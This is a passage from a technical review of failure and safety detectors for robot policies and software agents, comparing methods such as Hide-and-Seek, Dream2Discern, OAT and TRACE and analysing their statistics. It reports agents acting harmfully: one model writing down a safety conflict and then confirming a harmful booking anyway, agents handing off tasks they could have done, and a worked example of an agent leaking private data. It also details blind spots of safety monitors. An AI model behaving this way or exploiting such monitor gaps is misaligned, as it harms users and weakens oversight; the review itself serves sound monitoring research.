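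The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, and these sets are small. On LIBERO's familiar tasks, Park and colleagues have at most 35 calibration episodes, which leaves about 24 for group B. For $\alpha = 0.15$, $h$ would be the 22nd lowest of 24 values, and a new successful episode would raise a false alarm with probability 3/25, or 12%. But about one calibration set in nine would give a detector whose actual false alarm rate is above 20%. The lowest false alarm rate that 24 episodes can guarantee is 4%. On the real robot, with at most 12 calibration episodes, the lowest is about 11%.

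The guarantee does not hold on new tasks, because the calibration episodes come from familiar ones. Park and colleagues argue that exchangeability holds approximately, since average scores on successful episodes look similar for new and familiar tasks. But in Gu and colleagues' results, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than $\alpha$ allows on three of five benchmarks. Gu and colleagues also calibrated on episodes they had used to choose the detector's settings, which can make the calibration scores look better than later ones. Moving the camera or retraining the robot model would presumably break the guarantee too.

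Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only successful episodes and doesn't limit the number of missed failures.

On new tasks with $\pi_0$, replacing a constant conformal threshold with the time-varying one raised Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy from 0.703 to 0.892. With OpenVLA, the change made almost no difference (0.833 to 0.834).

### Results on familiar and new tasks

Park and colleagues tested three robot models. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ ran the ten long household tasks of LIBERO-10 in simulation, where OpenVLA succeeded in 51% of episodes and $\pi_0$ in 84%. A later model, $\pi_{0.5}$, ran ten simulated tasks from VLABench (40% success) and eight tasks on a real xArm 6 robot arm, four with cubes (61%) and four with kitchen objects (64%). Park and colleagues held out three tasks as "unseen" in each simulation benchmark and one in each group of real tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy,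 averaged over three random splits and over $\alpha$ values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. "Best other" is the best baseline in each row apart from SAFE. These other baselines measure how unusual the embeddings are, how uncertain the model is about its action, or how much repeated samples of the next action disagree.

| Test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Best other | Hide-and-Seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
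| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, seen | 0.670 | 0.823 | 0.758 | 0.852 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, unseen | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.671 | 0.834 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10, seen | 0.774 | 0.870 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10, unseen | 0.609 | 0.801 | 0.732 | 0.892 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench, seen | 0.629 | 0.788 | 0.642 | 0.856 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench, unseen | 0.484 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.713 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real cubes, seen | 0.723 | 0.992 | 0.699 | 0.966 |
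| $\pi_{0.5}$, real cubes, unseen | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.681 | 0.914 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real kitchen, seen | 0.846 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.968 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real kitchen, unseen | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.972 |

Hide-and-Seek is best in nine of the ten rows. SAFE-MLP beats it on the familiar cube tasks, despite the claim that Hide-and-Seek "consistently outperforms all baselines" on the real robot. On new VLABench tasks, its lead over a simple nearest-neighbour method is less than 1 point, well within the variation between splits.

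The headline gain of 11.7 points over SAFE-MLP comes from the new cube task. That test had 40 episodes per split, of which about 15 would be failures, so missing a single failure lowers the score by about 3 points. The new tasks on the real robot also closely resembled the training tasks. For example, one was to put a green cube in a container, where the training task used a yellow cube. This similarity may explain why Hide-and-Seek did so well on them, while SAFE-MLP did so poorly on new tasks in Gu and colleagues' more varied set.

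For $\pi_0$ on new tasks, Hide-and-Seek caught roughly 85% of failures and raised false alarms in about 7% of successful episodes, judging by its balanced accuracy and its accuracy weighted by class frequency. At these rates, 100 episodes with 16 failures would produce about 14 correct alarms and 6 false ones.

### What each loss contributes

The first loss does most of the work. The figures below are averages over familiar and new LIBERO-10 tasks.

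| Training | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied labels, same network | 0.649 | 0.702 |
| Second loss only | 0.579 | 0.601 |
| First loss only | 0.825 | 0.856 |
| Both losses | 0.843 | 0.888 |

Without the first loss, the scores have no meaningful rise for the second loss to sharpen. Adding the second loss to the first improves results by 1.8 and 3.2 points, which is within the typical variation between splits.

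Copying labels doesn't have to perform as badly as the gap of almost 20 points between copied labels and both losses suggests. SAFE-MLP also copies labels, and its averages on the same tasks are about 0.80 and 0.84. Its running sum probably averages out much of the label noise, whereas a single badly trained score can trigger an alarm in the copied-label version of Hide-and-Seek.

Context from other windows also helps. When Park and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that scores each window separately, balanced accuracy fell to 0.765 for OpenVLA and 0.743 for $\pi_0$. A single window can't show whether a stationary gripper is about to close on a mug or has been stuck for a minute.

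They also compared Hide-and-Seek with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model that was given the camera frames so far and classified the robot as failing or not at each step. Hide-and-Seek was 13.1 points more accurate (0.843 against 0.712) and more than 2,000 times as fast, at 0.001 seconds per step against 2.343. The speed difference is decisive for a moving robot. The accuracy comparison is less fair, because Hide-and-Seek had 210 training episodes from the same benchmark and a calibrated threshold to limit false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B had no such threshold, and a single "failing" result on any frame flagged the whole episode.

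### Early alarms and accurate alarms

Lowering the threshold makes alarms earlier but less accurate. In the mug example, a constant threshold of 0.55 gives an alarm only in window 5, when the mug falls. A threshold of 0.45 gives one in window 3, when the mug starts to slip. A threshold of 0.25 gives no earlier alarm in the failed episode, and the hesitation in the successful episode causes a false alarm. Developers set this trade-off through $\alpha$. When Park and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on new LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek had the best trade-off for both models.

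Hide-and-Seek used GPT-5.2 to watch each failed episode and mark where the failure began, then compared the alarms with that point. Hide-and-Seek's own alarms came before it on average, by 2 to 8% of the episode's length. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after it in three of four tests, and were late by 27% of the episode's length on new OpenVLA tasks. This delay is unsurprising because SAFE-MLP's score is a running sum, which takes time to grow.

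These averages include only the failures that a detector caught, and an alarm far too early can cancel out one far too late. The same applies to the average position of the sharpest rise in OpenVLA's scores, which is 41.7% of the way through an episode, against 40.1% for the marked onset. Four researchers agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.7% of their ratings, but they saw its answer before judging, which tends to increase agreement.

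An alarm before the onset of a failure may also be a lucky false alarm. Gu and colleagues report that SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of one model's failures after just one time step. Hardly anything can have gone wrong by then, so the detector may be recognising difficult tasks or awkward starting positions. This can help in deciding whether to let the robot try the task, but it isn't detecting an error.

Such alarms raise the score on the usual measure of timeliness, time-weighted accuracy, which is balanced accuracy with each caught failure counted as $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the time of the alarm. If every failure began 40% of the way through its episode, a detector that caught each one at its onset, with no false alarms, would score 0.80. A detector that flagged the same episodes at the start would score almost 1. On new tasks with OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.663 and SAFE-MLP 0.590.

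### Errors that the robot repairs

Hide-and-Seek's second loss assumes that a failure begins once and then lasts until the end of the episode. Suppose the robot drops the mug in window 2, picks it up again, and puts it in the wrong place in window 5, and the five windows score 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The sharpest rise is in window 2. The scores average 0.375 from that window on and 0.1 before it, so with a margin of 0.5 the loss is 0.225. Training to reduce this loss raises the scores of windows 3 and 4, even though the robot did nothing wrong in them.

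The first loss has a related problem. In this episode, it raises the score of the dropped mug because that score is the highest. If the robot had corrected the same mistake and succeeded, the loss would have lowered the score. That is reasonable for a detector that predicts the outcome, but not for one that has to report mistakes.

The published tests can't show how much this matters. Park and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to look for the earliest irreversible mistake or the point where the robot was clearly beyond recovery, so their reference onsets rest on the same assumption. Gu and colleagues had people mark the onsets, and the markers had trouble when a robot froze but might still recover, or kept missing a grasp until time ran out. Nobody marked the errors that robots repaired in successful episodes.

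Software agents also often make errors and then repair them. A developer using Hide-and-Seek on such runs could compare only the few windows on either side of the sharpest rise, which would leave the later, healthy steps alone. Dropping the second loss is simpler, and on the robot tasks it reduced performance by only 2 to 3 points.

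## Detecting software-agent failures from run outcomes

A software agent's run leaves a text log, and a test suite or database check labels the run as passed or failed. Rahman and colleagues studied runs from three benchmarks. The runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real code; 33 on TerminalBench, where they carry out command-line tasks; and 10 on BixBench, where they analyse biological data.

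### Where runs go wrong

In failed runs, the first mistake usually comes well before the end. Its median position is step 14 on SWE-bench, where the median failed run has 23 steps, and step 7 on TerminalBench, where the median is 24. More mistakes tend to follow. On SWE-bench, a step is wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. On TerminalBench, the rates are 5% and 58%.

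The label counts imply about three wrong steps per flawed SWE-bench run and seven or eight per flawed TerminalBench run, or witness rates of roughly 10% and 20% respectively. At these rates dilution is a minor problem, and telling causes from consequences is harder. Bad actions, such as invalid commands, make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors make up 35% and 46%. A detector that reacts to error messages will therefore often find the consequences of an earlier mistake. The final step is little help in finding mistakes, since about 84% of failed coding and terminal runs end on a step that annotators marked as correct.

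The outcome label also depends on what happens after the mistake. Agents still solved the task in 72% of SWE-bench runs with a mistake, but in only 19% of such TerminalBench runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a coding agent can see from failing tests that something is wrong. A run with the same kind of mistake will therefore usually be labelled "passed" on SWE-bench and "failed" on TerminalBench.

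Better failure detection can help a developer choose among an agent's several attempts at a task. Scout, a language model with 4 billion parameters trained on runs with a label for every step, estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, which was absent from Scout's training data. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the largest gain amounts to seven or eight tasks.

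The selection uses one score per attempt, so these gains reflect how well Scout judges whole runs. They don't show that identifying the right step helped, or that training Scout on step labels worked better than training it on outcome labels would have.

### Prefixes that inherit the outcome

*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector without step labels. Each training example is a prefix of a run, labelled with the run's final outcome. A prefix of a failed run is therefore labelled "failure" even if it ends before the first mistake, in which case the label is correct only as a forecast. A partly fine-tuned language model reads the prefix, and a small classifier turns the hidden state at the last token into a failure score.

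Editing recorded runs could provide more training data, but an edit can change the outcome. In one experiment, agents continued from recorded runs after an action or tool response was changed. Of the continuations from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded, so copying the original failure label would usually have been wrong.

Dream2Discern instead leaves the text and labels alone and makes the recorded prefixes harder for the current detector:

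1. It takes a batch with equal numbers of prefixes from failed and successful runs.
2. With the detector fixed, it looks for a small change to the attention weights that raises the average loss on the batch. It tries the direction in which the loss rises fastest and halves the step up to five times if the loss doesn't go up.
3. With this change in place, it trains the detector to predict the original labels.
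4. It removes the change and repeats the procedure with a new batch.

If the change has size $\rho$ and $g$ is the steepest rise in loss per unit of change, the loss in the third step is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} \approx \mathcal{L} + \rho\, g .$$

Training therefore lowers the ordinary loss and favours detectors whose loss changes less when their weights change slightly. The "hard cases" are the same prefixes with distorted internal representations. Distorting the representations adds no new kind of failure to the data, and it can't show whether a failed run's early prefix was difficult because it contained a subtle mistake or because it contained no mistake.

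The team tested the detector on AFTraj-2K, which covers mathematics, coding and tool use, and on StepShield, a set of agent runs for testing safety monitors. StepShield's test runs come from incident templates that the training data don't contain. The team also adapted the two robot detectors from the previous section. The three trained detectors in the table use Qwen3 8B.

| Detector | AFTraj-2K: AUC | AFTraj-2K: accuracy | StepShield: AUC | StepShield: accuracy |
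| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 0.93 | 85.7% | 0.79 | 61.7% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.90 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 69.8% |
| Dream2Discern | 0.96 | 91.5% | 0.94 | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.71 | 63.9% | 0.96 | 87.0% |

Most of Dream2Discern's lead seems to come from fine-tuning a language model on copied outcomes rather than from the hard cases. Without the hard cases, the same detector reached an AUC of 0.94 and about 90% accuracy on AFTraj-2K, and 0.94 and 88% on StepShield. Across two model sizes and both benchmarks, adding the hard cases changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +5.6 points. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 332 and 216 runs, in which case the change ranged from two fewer runs classified correctly to 12 more. AUC rose in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.1 points.

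Catching nearly every failure still causes many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of failed runs, the 8B version also flagged 32% of successful runs on AFTraj-2K and 53% on StepShield.

### Learning only from successful runs

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, OAT, only on successful runs. OAT learns how these runs develop, then marks the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. It needs the outcome label first because it doesn't determine whether a run failed.

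1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the run. OAT averages the last-layer hidden states within each step and compresses the result to a vector $h_t$ of 64 numbers.
2. It rescales time so that step $t$ of $T$ falls at $u = t/T$, and draws a smooth curve $X(u)$ through the step vectors.
3. A latent state $z$ starts from the vector for the user's request and changes as the curve moves:

$$dz = f(u, z)\, dX(u),$$

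where $f$ is a small neural network. This is a neural controlled differential equation.

4. A linear map turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat h_t$ of each step vector. Training minimises the squared error on successful runs.
5. In a failed run, the same error, $e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2$, is the anomaly score of step $t$.

OAT then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. The threshold is the 80th percentile of step scores in held-out successful runs, so it flags about one normal step in five.

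The curve gives the model the vectors it has to reconstruct. If the latent state is large enough, $f$ could copy them and reconstruct even bad steps without error. The small training set and early stopping presumably prevent this, but nothing in the loss does. OAT also needs the finished run, since both $u = t/T$ and the curve depend on later steps. As published, it can therefore trace a failure very quickly after the run but can't raise an alarm during it.

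Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and tested OAT on 88 failed runs in which they had marked the steps that contributed to the failure. They then tested it on Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs that experts annotated for Zhang, Yin and colleagues. AUC here measures how well the scores rank bad steps above harmless ones within a run.

| Method | MCP-Atlas: F1 | MCP-Atlas: AUC | Who&When: F1 | Who&When: AUC |
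| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | – | – |
| OAT, three steps | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

OAT beats prompted language models by more than 20 points in F1, but an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that scores each step separately, comes within 1 to 3 points of OAT. Modelling the course of the run therefore adds little on this measure. The number of guesses matters more. One random step found 25% of the marked steps on MCP-Atlas, so three random steps would find up to about 74%, and OAT's three found 71%. The random figure is imprecise because it seems to come from a single draw per run, but the signal is also modest when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the number of guesses.

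OAT's F1 roughly halves on Who&When, but its AUC rises. The drop in F1 overstates the loss on new domains, because Who&When marks only one step per run and three guesses can't have a precision above one third. OAT adjusts to the new domain in two ways. It fits the Who&When vectors to the statistics of the training vectors, which requires a collection of unlabelled runs from the new domain, and it uses a learned gate to weaken unfamiliar movements of the curve. The gate raises AUC by 0.172 on Who&When but lowers it by 0.028 on MCP-Atlas.

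OAT took 7 milliseconds per run on MCP-Atlas and 16 on Who&When, compared with about 4 seconds for GPT-4o and almost 40 for GPT-5. The claimed speed-up of 200 to 5,000 times assumes the hidden states are already available. If a developer has to compute them, a run takes about one second on two H200 GPUs, and the speed-up falls to 4 to 35 times.

### How far run length and repetition go

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ask how much of a detector's performance a simple rule could match. They did not test Dream2Discern or OAT, but the same comparison applies to both. The agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop, and a run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. The main test set has 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, of which 64 succeeded.

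Their own detector also learns only from successful runs, but is simpler than OAT. It records the model's activations just before each action, measures how many standard deviations they lie from the average over successful runs, and takes the maximum over the steps.

| Signal | AUC, all runs | Airline | Shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
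| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 | – | – |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Distance of the activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Naagarajan and Streif emphasise that activations beat transcript length by 0.147 AUC. Their lead over the number of steps is only 0.071, and it almost disappears on the airline tasks (0.783 against 0.769). Activations do much better on the shop tasks, though only 18 of those runs succeeded. When the team removed the part of the score that transcript length predicts, the overall AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, which is still above chance, so the activations contain information beyond transcript length.

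Repetition is a weak signal because agents that give up early often don't repeat tool calls. A detector that looks for repeated calls found some in 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Text is also unreliable, because the text detector depended partly on which model wrote the customer's messages. When an open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose slightly.

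On a smaller set of 165 runs, a classifier trained on average activations and outcome labels had an AUC of 0.793. Naagarajan and Streif report 0.842 for the success-only detector and conclude that leaving out failure labels does not hurt performance. But they scored successful runs against a reference that included those runs. With each run held out, the AUC is 0.781, so the two approaches are about equal. The set has only 21 successes, too few to show how well either approach could do with plenty of data.

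### Task difficulty as a shortcut

A detector can predict outcome labels by recognising tasks that usually fail, without detecting anything that went wrong in the run itself. Suppose half the tasks are easy and fail 20% of the time, and the other half are hard and fail 80% of the time. A detector that recognises hard tasks from the request and ignores everything the agent does has an AUC of 0.80.

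Testing on new tasks doesn't rule out this shortcut, because signs of difficulty, such as a long request, appear in those tasks too. A better control is to score each run before the agent's first action, when only the task is visible, and measure how much the later steps improve the predictions. Another is to run each task several times and compare failed runs only with successful runs of the same task, which lowers the AUC in the example to 0.5. Choosing the best of several attempts also compares runs of the same task, so Scout's gains can't come from recognising difficult tasks.

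Evaluations should control for run length, because failed attempts at a task may also be longer. For AUC, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues score each run by its highest prefix score, which gives longer runs more chances to score high. If the scores were pure noise, and failed runs had 20 prefixes while successful ones had 10, the highest of the 30 scores would be in the failed run two times out of three, giving an AUC of 0.67. Real prefix scores depend on each other, which makes the effect smaller, but their main comparison has no baseline that only counts steps. Comparing runs at the same step number removes the advantage of length, as Gu and colleagues did for robots by cutting episodes to equal length. Any length baseline should also be fitted separately for each domain, because in the customer-service data, failed runs were longer on airline tasks and slightly shorter on shop tasks.

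### Language-model judges

A developer can also skip training and ask a language model whether the run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral Small 24B as a judge, and it classified 99% of the customer-service runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probabilities behind its answers gave an AUC of 0.433, which is worse than chance. A correct refusal and a premature one can end with the same polite message, so the transcript doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell them apart. A judge with access to the database would have an easier task.

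Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on recognising flawed runs, and the judges were clearly useful only on the short BixBench runs. There the best judge had an F1 of 80.0%, compared with 54.3% for flagging every run. On TerminalBench the best judge reached 88.2%, but flagging every run would give 85.7%. On SWE-bench GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, 69.9%, but flagging every run would give 67.5%, because 306 of the 600 runs were flawed. The judges also erred in different directions. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of flawed runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%.

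Finding the first mistake was even harder. The best judge identified the exact step in 26.8% of flawed runs on SWE-bench and 32.3% on TerminalBench. When answers within three steps counted as correct, GPT-5.5's accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 21.9% to 48.7%, so judges often miss by only a few steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Judges seem to do best when the harm is visible in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.96 on StepShield's safety incidents, slightly above Dream2Discern's, but only 0.71 on AFTraj-2K.

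### Failures by omission

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The agent looks up the customer's details and then politely transfers the conversation to a human, although it could have made the change itself. The run fails because the agent never makes the change, but no tool returns an error and no record is damaged.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs to measure how often a single step made success impossible. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. They counted a step as decisive if it made this impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step. The share was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on shop tasks. In the other failures, the required state was still reachable when the agent stopped.

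When an agent fails by omitting a required action, every fragment can have $y_i = 0$ even though the run has $Y = 1$. This violates the standard multiple-instance learning assumption that a positive run contains at least one positive fragment. Even a perfect scorer of harmful actions would give every step a low score, so a detector that takes the maximum would pass the run. Detecting the omission requires knowing what the task needed and comparing the request with the final state, for example by checking whether the agent ever called the function that changes a reservation.

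The activation detector still catches some omissions, probably because the agent's state looks unusual when it gives up. But on 73 failures without any tool error, its AUC was only 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

The share of failures that count as omissions depends on the environment and the definition. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 87% of failures in the telecom tasks had an unrecoverable step. Among 198 failed SWE-bench runs, 8% had one, because a correct patch can repair almost any bad edit. That share rises to 52% if a step counts as decisive once the reference patch no longer fits the edited code. Rahman and colleagues' annotators found no single first mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

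### Testing localisation on Who&When

Outcome labels can't show whether a detector has found the right fragment, and step labels can mislead if their positions are predictable. When the failure is an omission, Naagarajan and Streif follow the convention of labelling the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one. A rule that always picks the last step therefore matches the label in 88% of Llama 3.1 8B's failed airline runs and 96% of its failed shop runs, while their activation method matches it in 53% and 12%. On the 38 failures where replay confirmed the step, the best positional rule is right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing, which is right 43% of the time because these runs are short.

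They therefore report a method's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best rule that reads no content. For Who&When, the table also includes the best published accuracies they list for identifying the decisive step. The 126 algorithm-generated logs average 9 steps, and the 58 hand-crafted logs average 52.

| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random step | 12.0% | 4.2% |
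| Always the first step, or always the last | 15.9% (first) | 12.1% (last) |
| Best fixed step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| Best result in the original paper | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3% |

AgenTracer, a model trained on annotated failures, scored 42.9% when given the task's correct answer and 37.3% without it. On the short logs, RAFFLES, a method based on language-model reasoning, does much better than any rule that picks a step by its position. On the long logs, the best method finds the decisive step in 17 of 58 logs, compared with seven for always naming the last step.

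OAT's three guesses include the decisive step in 45% of all the logs. The fair comparison is with a positional rule that also makes three guesses, not with the single guesses in the table. On the algorithm-generated logs, always guessing just the first two steps would include the decisive step about 42% of the time.

Annotators and detectors also need to define the decisive step in the same way. Most of the Mistral judge's apparent errors on airline runs came from a difference in definition. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that an omission's decisive step is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy on those runs rose from 41% to 85%.

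A test set of this kind can be fairly small. About 80 annotated failures are enough to measure an accuracy near 30% to within 10 points. Annotating them would take about 36 hours at the speed of the Who&When experts, and measuring the accuracy to within 5 points would take about 145 hours.

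## Failures visible only in a combination of steps

Suppose an agent is writing a public update on a software project. At step 30 it reads a private file of customer complaints, which it needs for the task and is allowed to read. At step 900 it posts the update on the project's public page, which is also part of its job. Three sentences of the post come from the private file. Nothing in them shows where they came from, so an annotator who saw only step 30 or only step 900 would call that step harmless. As with omissions, every fragment has $y_i = 0$ although the run has $Y = 1$.

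*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots and the harm is visible only by combining information from several pages. In one, an agent books a spa session for a client. One page records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the session as being in a 40 °C hot tub. To check that no single page reveals the harm, Zhou and colleagues showed a language model pages from harmful and harmless versions of each task. With only the page about the person or only the page about the session, the model's verdicts did not separate the two versions on average. With all the pages, its verdicts separated them with a score of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

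### What each pooling rule can express

Suppose the read and the post each score 0.4, every other step scores 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. A detector that uses the maximum step score misses the leak, because the maximum is only 0.4. The mean, the top-k mean, rolling means, softmax weighting and attention over scores are all weighted averages of the step scores, so they can't exceed 0.4 either. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.35, the maximum catches the leak but also flags every run that contains either step, even without the other.

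The mean of the top two scores does a little better. A run with only one of the two steps gets 0.25 and the leak gets 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them. But a run with two private reads also gets 0.4, and changing the scores can't prevent all false alarms of this kind. If a read scores $a$ and a post scores $b$, the leak gets $(a+b)/2$, two reads get $a$ and two posts get $b$. Since $(a+b)/2$ can't be higher than both $a$ and $b$, any threshold that flags the leak also flags two reads or two posts.

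With feature-wise maximum pooling, a linear head can flag a trajectory only when both steps occur, such as reading the password file and posting to an outside server in the earlier example. But it also flags a trajectory where the agent posts at step 30 and reads the file at step 900, which leaks nothing. Fujikawa and Sato explicitly require the result not to depend on order, because they treat an answer as an unordered set of tokens.

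A developer can restore the order by including each step's position in its features. Let $r_i = 1$ if step $i$ reads a private file and $p_i = 1$ if it posts publicly, with 0 otherwise, and pool

$$v_1 = \max_i \; r_i\left(1 - \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad v_2 = \max_i \; p_i\,\frac{i}{n} .$$

If a run contains both kinds of step, $v_1 + v_2$ equals 1 plus the distance from the earliest read to the latest post, divided by $n$. The sum is therefore above 1 exactly when some post follows some read. In a run of 1,000 steps, the sum is $0.97 + 0.90 = 1.87$ for the leak and $0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13$ for the reverse order. If the post comes immediately after the read, the sum is only 1.001, barely above the threshold. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem, because it can store a mark when the agent reads the file and check for it at every later post.

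Single-head attention is more fragile. In a 1,000-step run, if the read and the post each contribute 1 to the linear head, the other steps contribute 0, and the query scores of the read and the post are 5 higher than the rest, then one of them alone gives 0.13 and both give 0.23. Only a run with both exceeds a threshold of 0.2. If their query scores are 12 higher, one gives 0.994 and both give 0.997, because a single step already takes nearly all the weight. With smaller gaps, the contributions add up, but longer runs dilute them, as happened with the Gemini attention probes.

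A nonlinear classifier after the pooling can recognise an even mixture of the two features. But if the post's query score is 5 higher than the read's, the post gets more than 99% of the weight they share, and the pooled vector is close to that of a post alone. With two heads, one for each kind of step, the post and the read no longer compete for weight.

| Rule | Separates the leak from one of its steps alone | Separates it from two steps of the same kind | Separates it from the reverse order |
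| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of step scores | no | no | no |
| Mean of the top two scores | yes | no | no |
| One attention head, linear classifier | only if neither step takes nearly all the weight | no | no |
| Feature-wise maximum, linear head | yes | yes | no |
| Feature-wise maximum with positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrent network | yes | yes | yes |

A run that reads a private file and then posts something publicly hasn't necessarily leaked anything. If 30% of honest runs read a private file and 20% post something publicly, independently of each other, 6% do both and about 3% do both with the read first. The detector also has to determine whether the posted text came from the file. Marking the two steps separately isn't enough for this, because it depends on how their contents are related.

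### When one step already encodes the other

If the file's contents are still in a language model's context at step 900, the model's activations at the post may represent "this text comes from the private file". If they do, the leak has one clearly bad fragment, and taking the maximum score over fragments is enough to catch it. There is also no need to check separately that step 30 came before step 900, because the model reads from left to right and its activations at the post can depend only on the text up to that point. A scorer that sees only the text of step 900 lacks this information.

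However, agents often drop old material from their context. Zhou and colleagues' agents kept their own earlier messages but only the two previous screenshots, and most facts appeared only in screenshots. Just before the final confirmation of harmful bookings, the team asked one model whether the action should go ahead. The model objected in 29 to 45% of cases when the record it was viewing contained the decisive personal fact, but in only 2 to 14% when the fact had been in an email it had opened earlier. A probe on the model's activations at that point would probably do no better, since the fact was usually no longer in the input. Running the complete log through a separate model avoids the problem if the log fits in that model's context.

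A model can have all the facts in context and still fail to connect them. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages of a task together, models that reasoned first objected to 90–97% of harmful bookings and 9–15% of harmless ones. Without reasoning, models objected to 62–73% of harmful bookings and 38–44% of harmless ones. Probes on Gemini's activations also missed more than a fifth of attacks spread over several turns.

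An agent's written reasoning can make these failures much easier to detect, because it may put both facts into one sentence. In 81 to 87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning needs only the maximum step score to catch these runs. This won't work for agents that don't reason in writing. Another DeepSeek model, with reasoning switched off, never mentioned the decisive fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs.

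### How TRACE compresses a run

A detector can also learn to combine distant steps itself. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence in long trajectories into three types. Sparse evidence is a few decisive passages among much harmless text. Delayed evidence is an early cue that matters only because of something that happens much later. Compositional evidence is a set of passages that are harmful only in combination. The evidence of the leak is both delayed and compositional.

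Their detector, TRACE, uses two copies of the same language model, a compressor and a reader:

1. The compressor receives the whole trajectory $\tau$, followed by 16 learned query vectors. Its last-layer activations at those 16 positions are the compressed state $S$.
2. A linear map converts $S$ into the reader's input format, and TRACE appends the result to the original trajectory.
3. The reader processes both, and a linear classifier turns its final activation into the probability that the trajectory is unsafe:

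$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_{\text{end}}\big([\tau;\, S]\big)\right).$$

4. Training compares $\hat p$ with the whole-trajectory label. It adjusts the query vectors, small additions to the compressor's weights (LoRA adapters) and the classifier weights $w$, while the reader's own weights stay fixed.

Because the query vectors come after the trajectory, each can attend to step 30 and step 900 together. The compressor also receives the order of the steps, so the design can represent the leak, including the relation between the file and the post. Details that $S$ omits are still available because the original text remains in the reader's input. However, the design requires a second pass over the trajectory. TRACE needed 32 GB of memory in one test, compared with 15 GB for a single fine-tuned model.

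### Combined evidence or a stronger reader

Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and with MAGE, a monitor that updates a written memory of up to 512 tokens during the run. They used three benchmarks of agent records, ASSEBench, Pre-Ex-Bench and R-Judge. To diagnose performance separately by type of evidence, they sampled 500 texts from LongSafety, a benchmark of long documents and conversations, and excluded those that mixed types. The table gives accuracy with Qwen3 8B.

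| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% | 61.3% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
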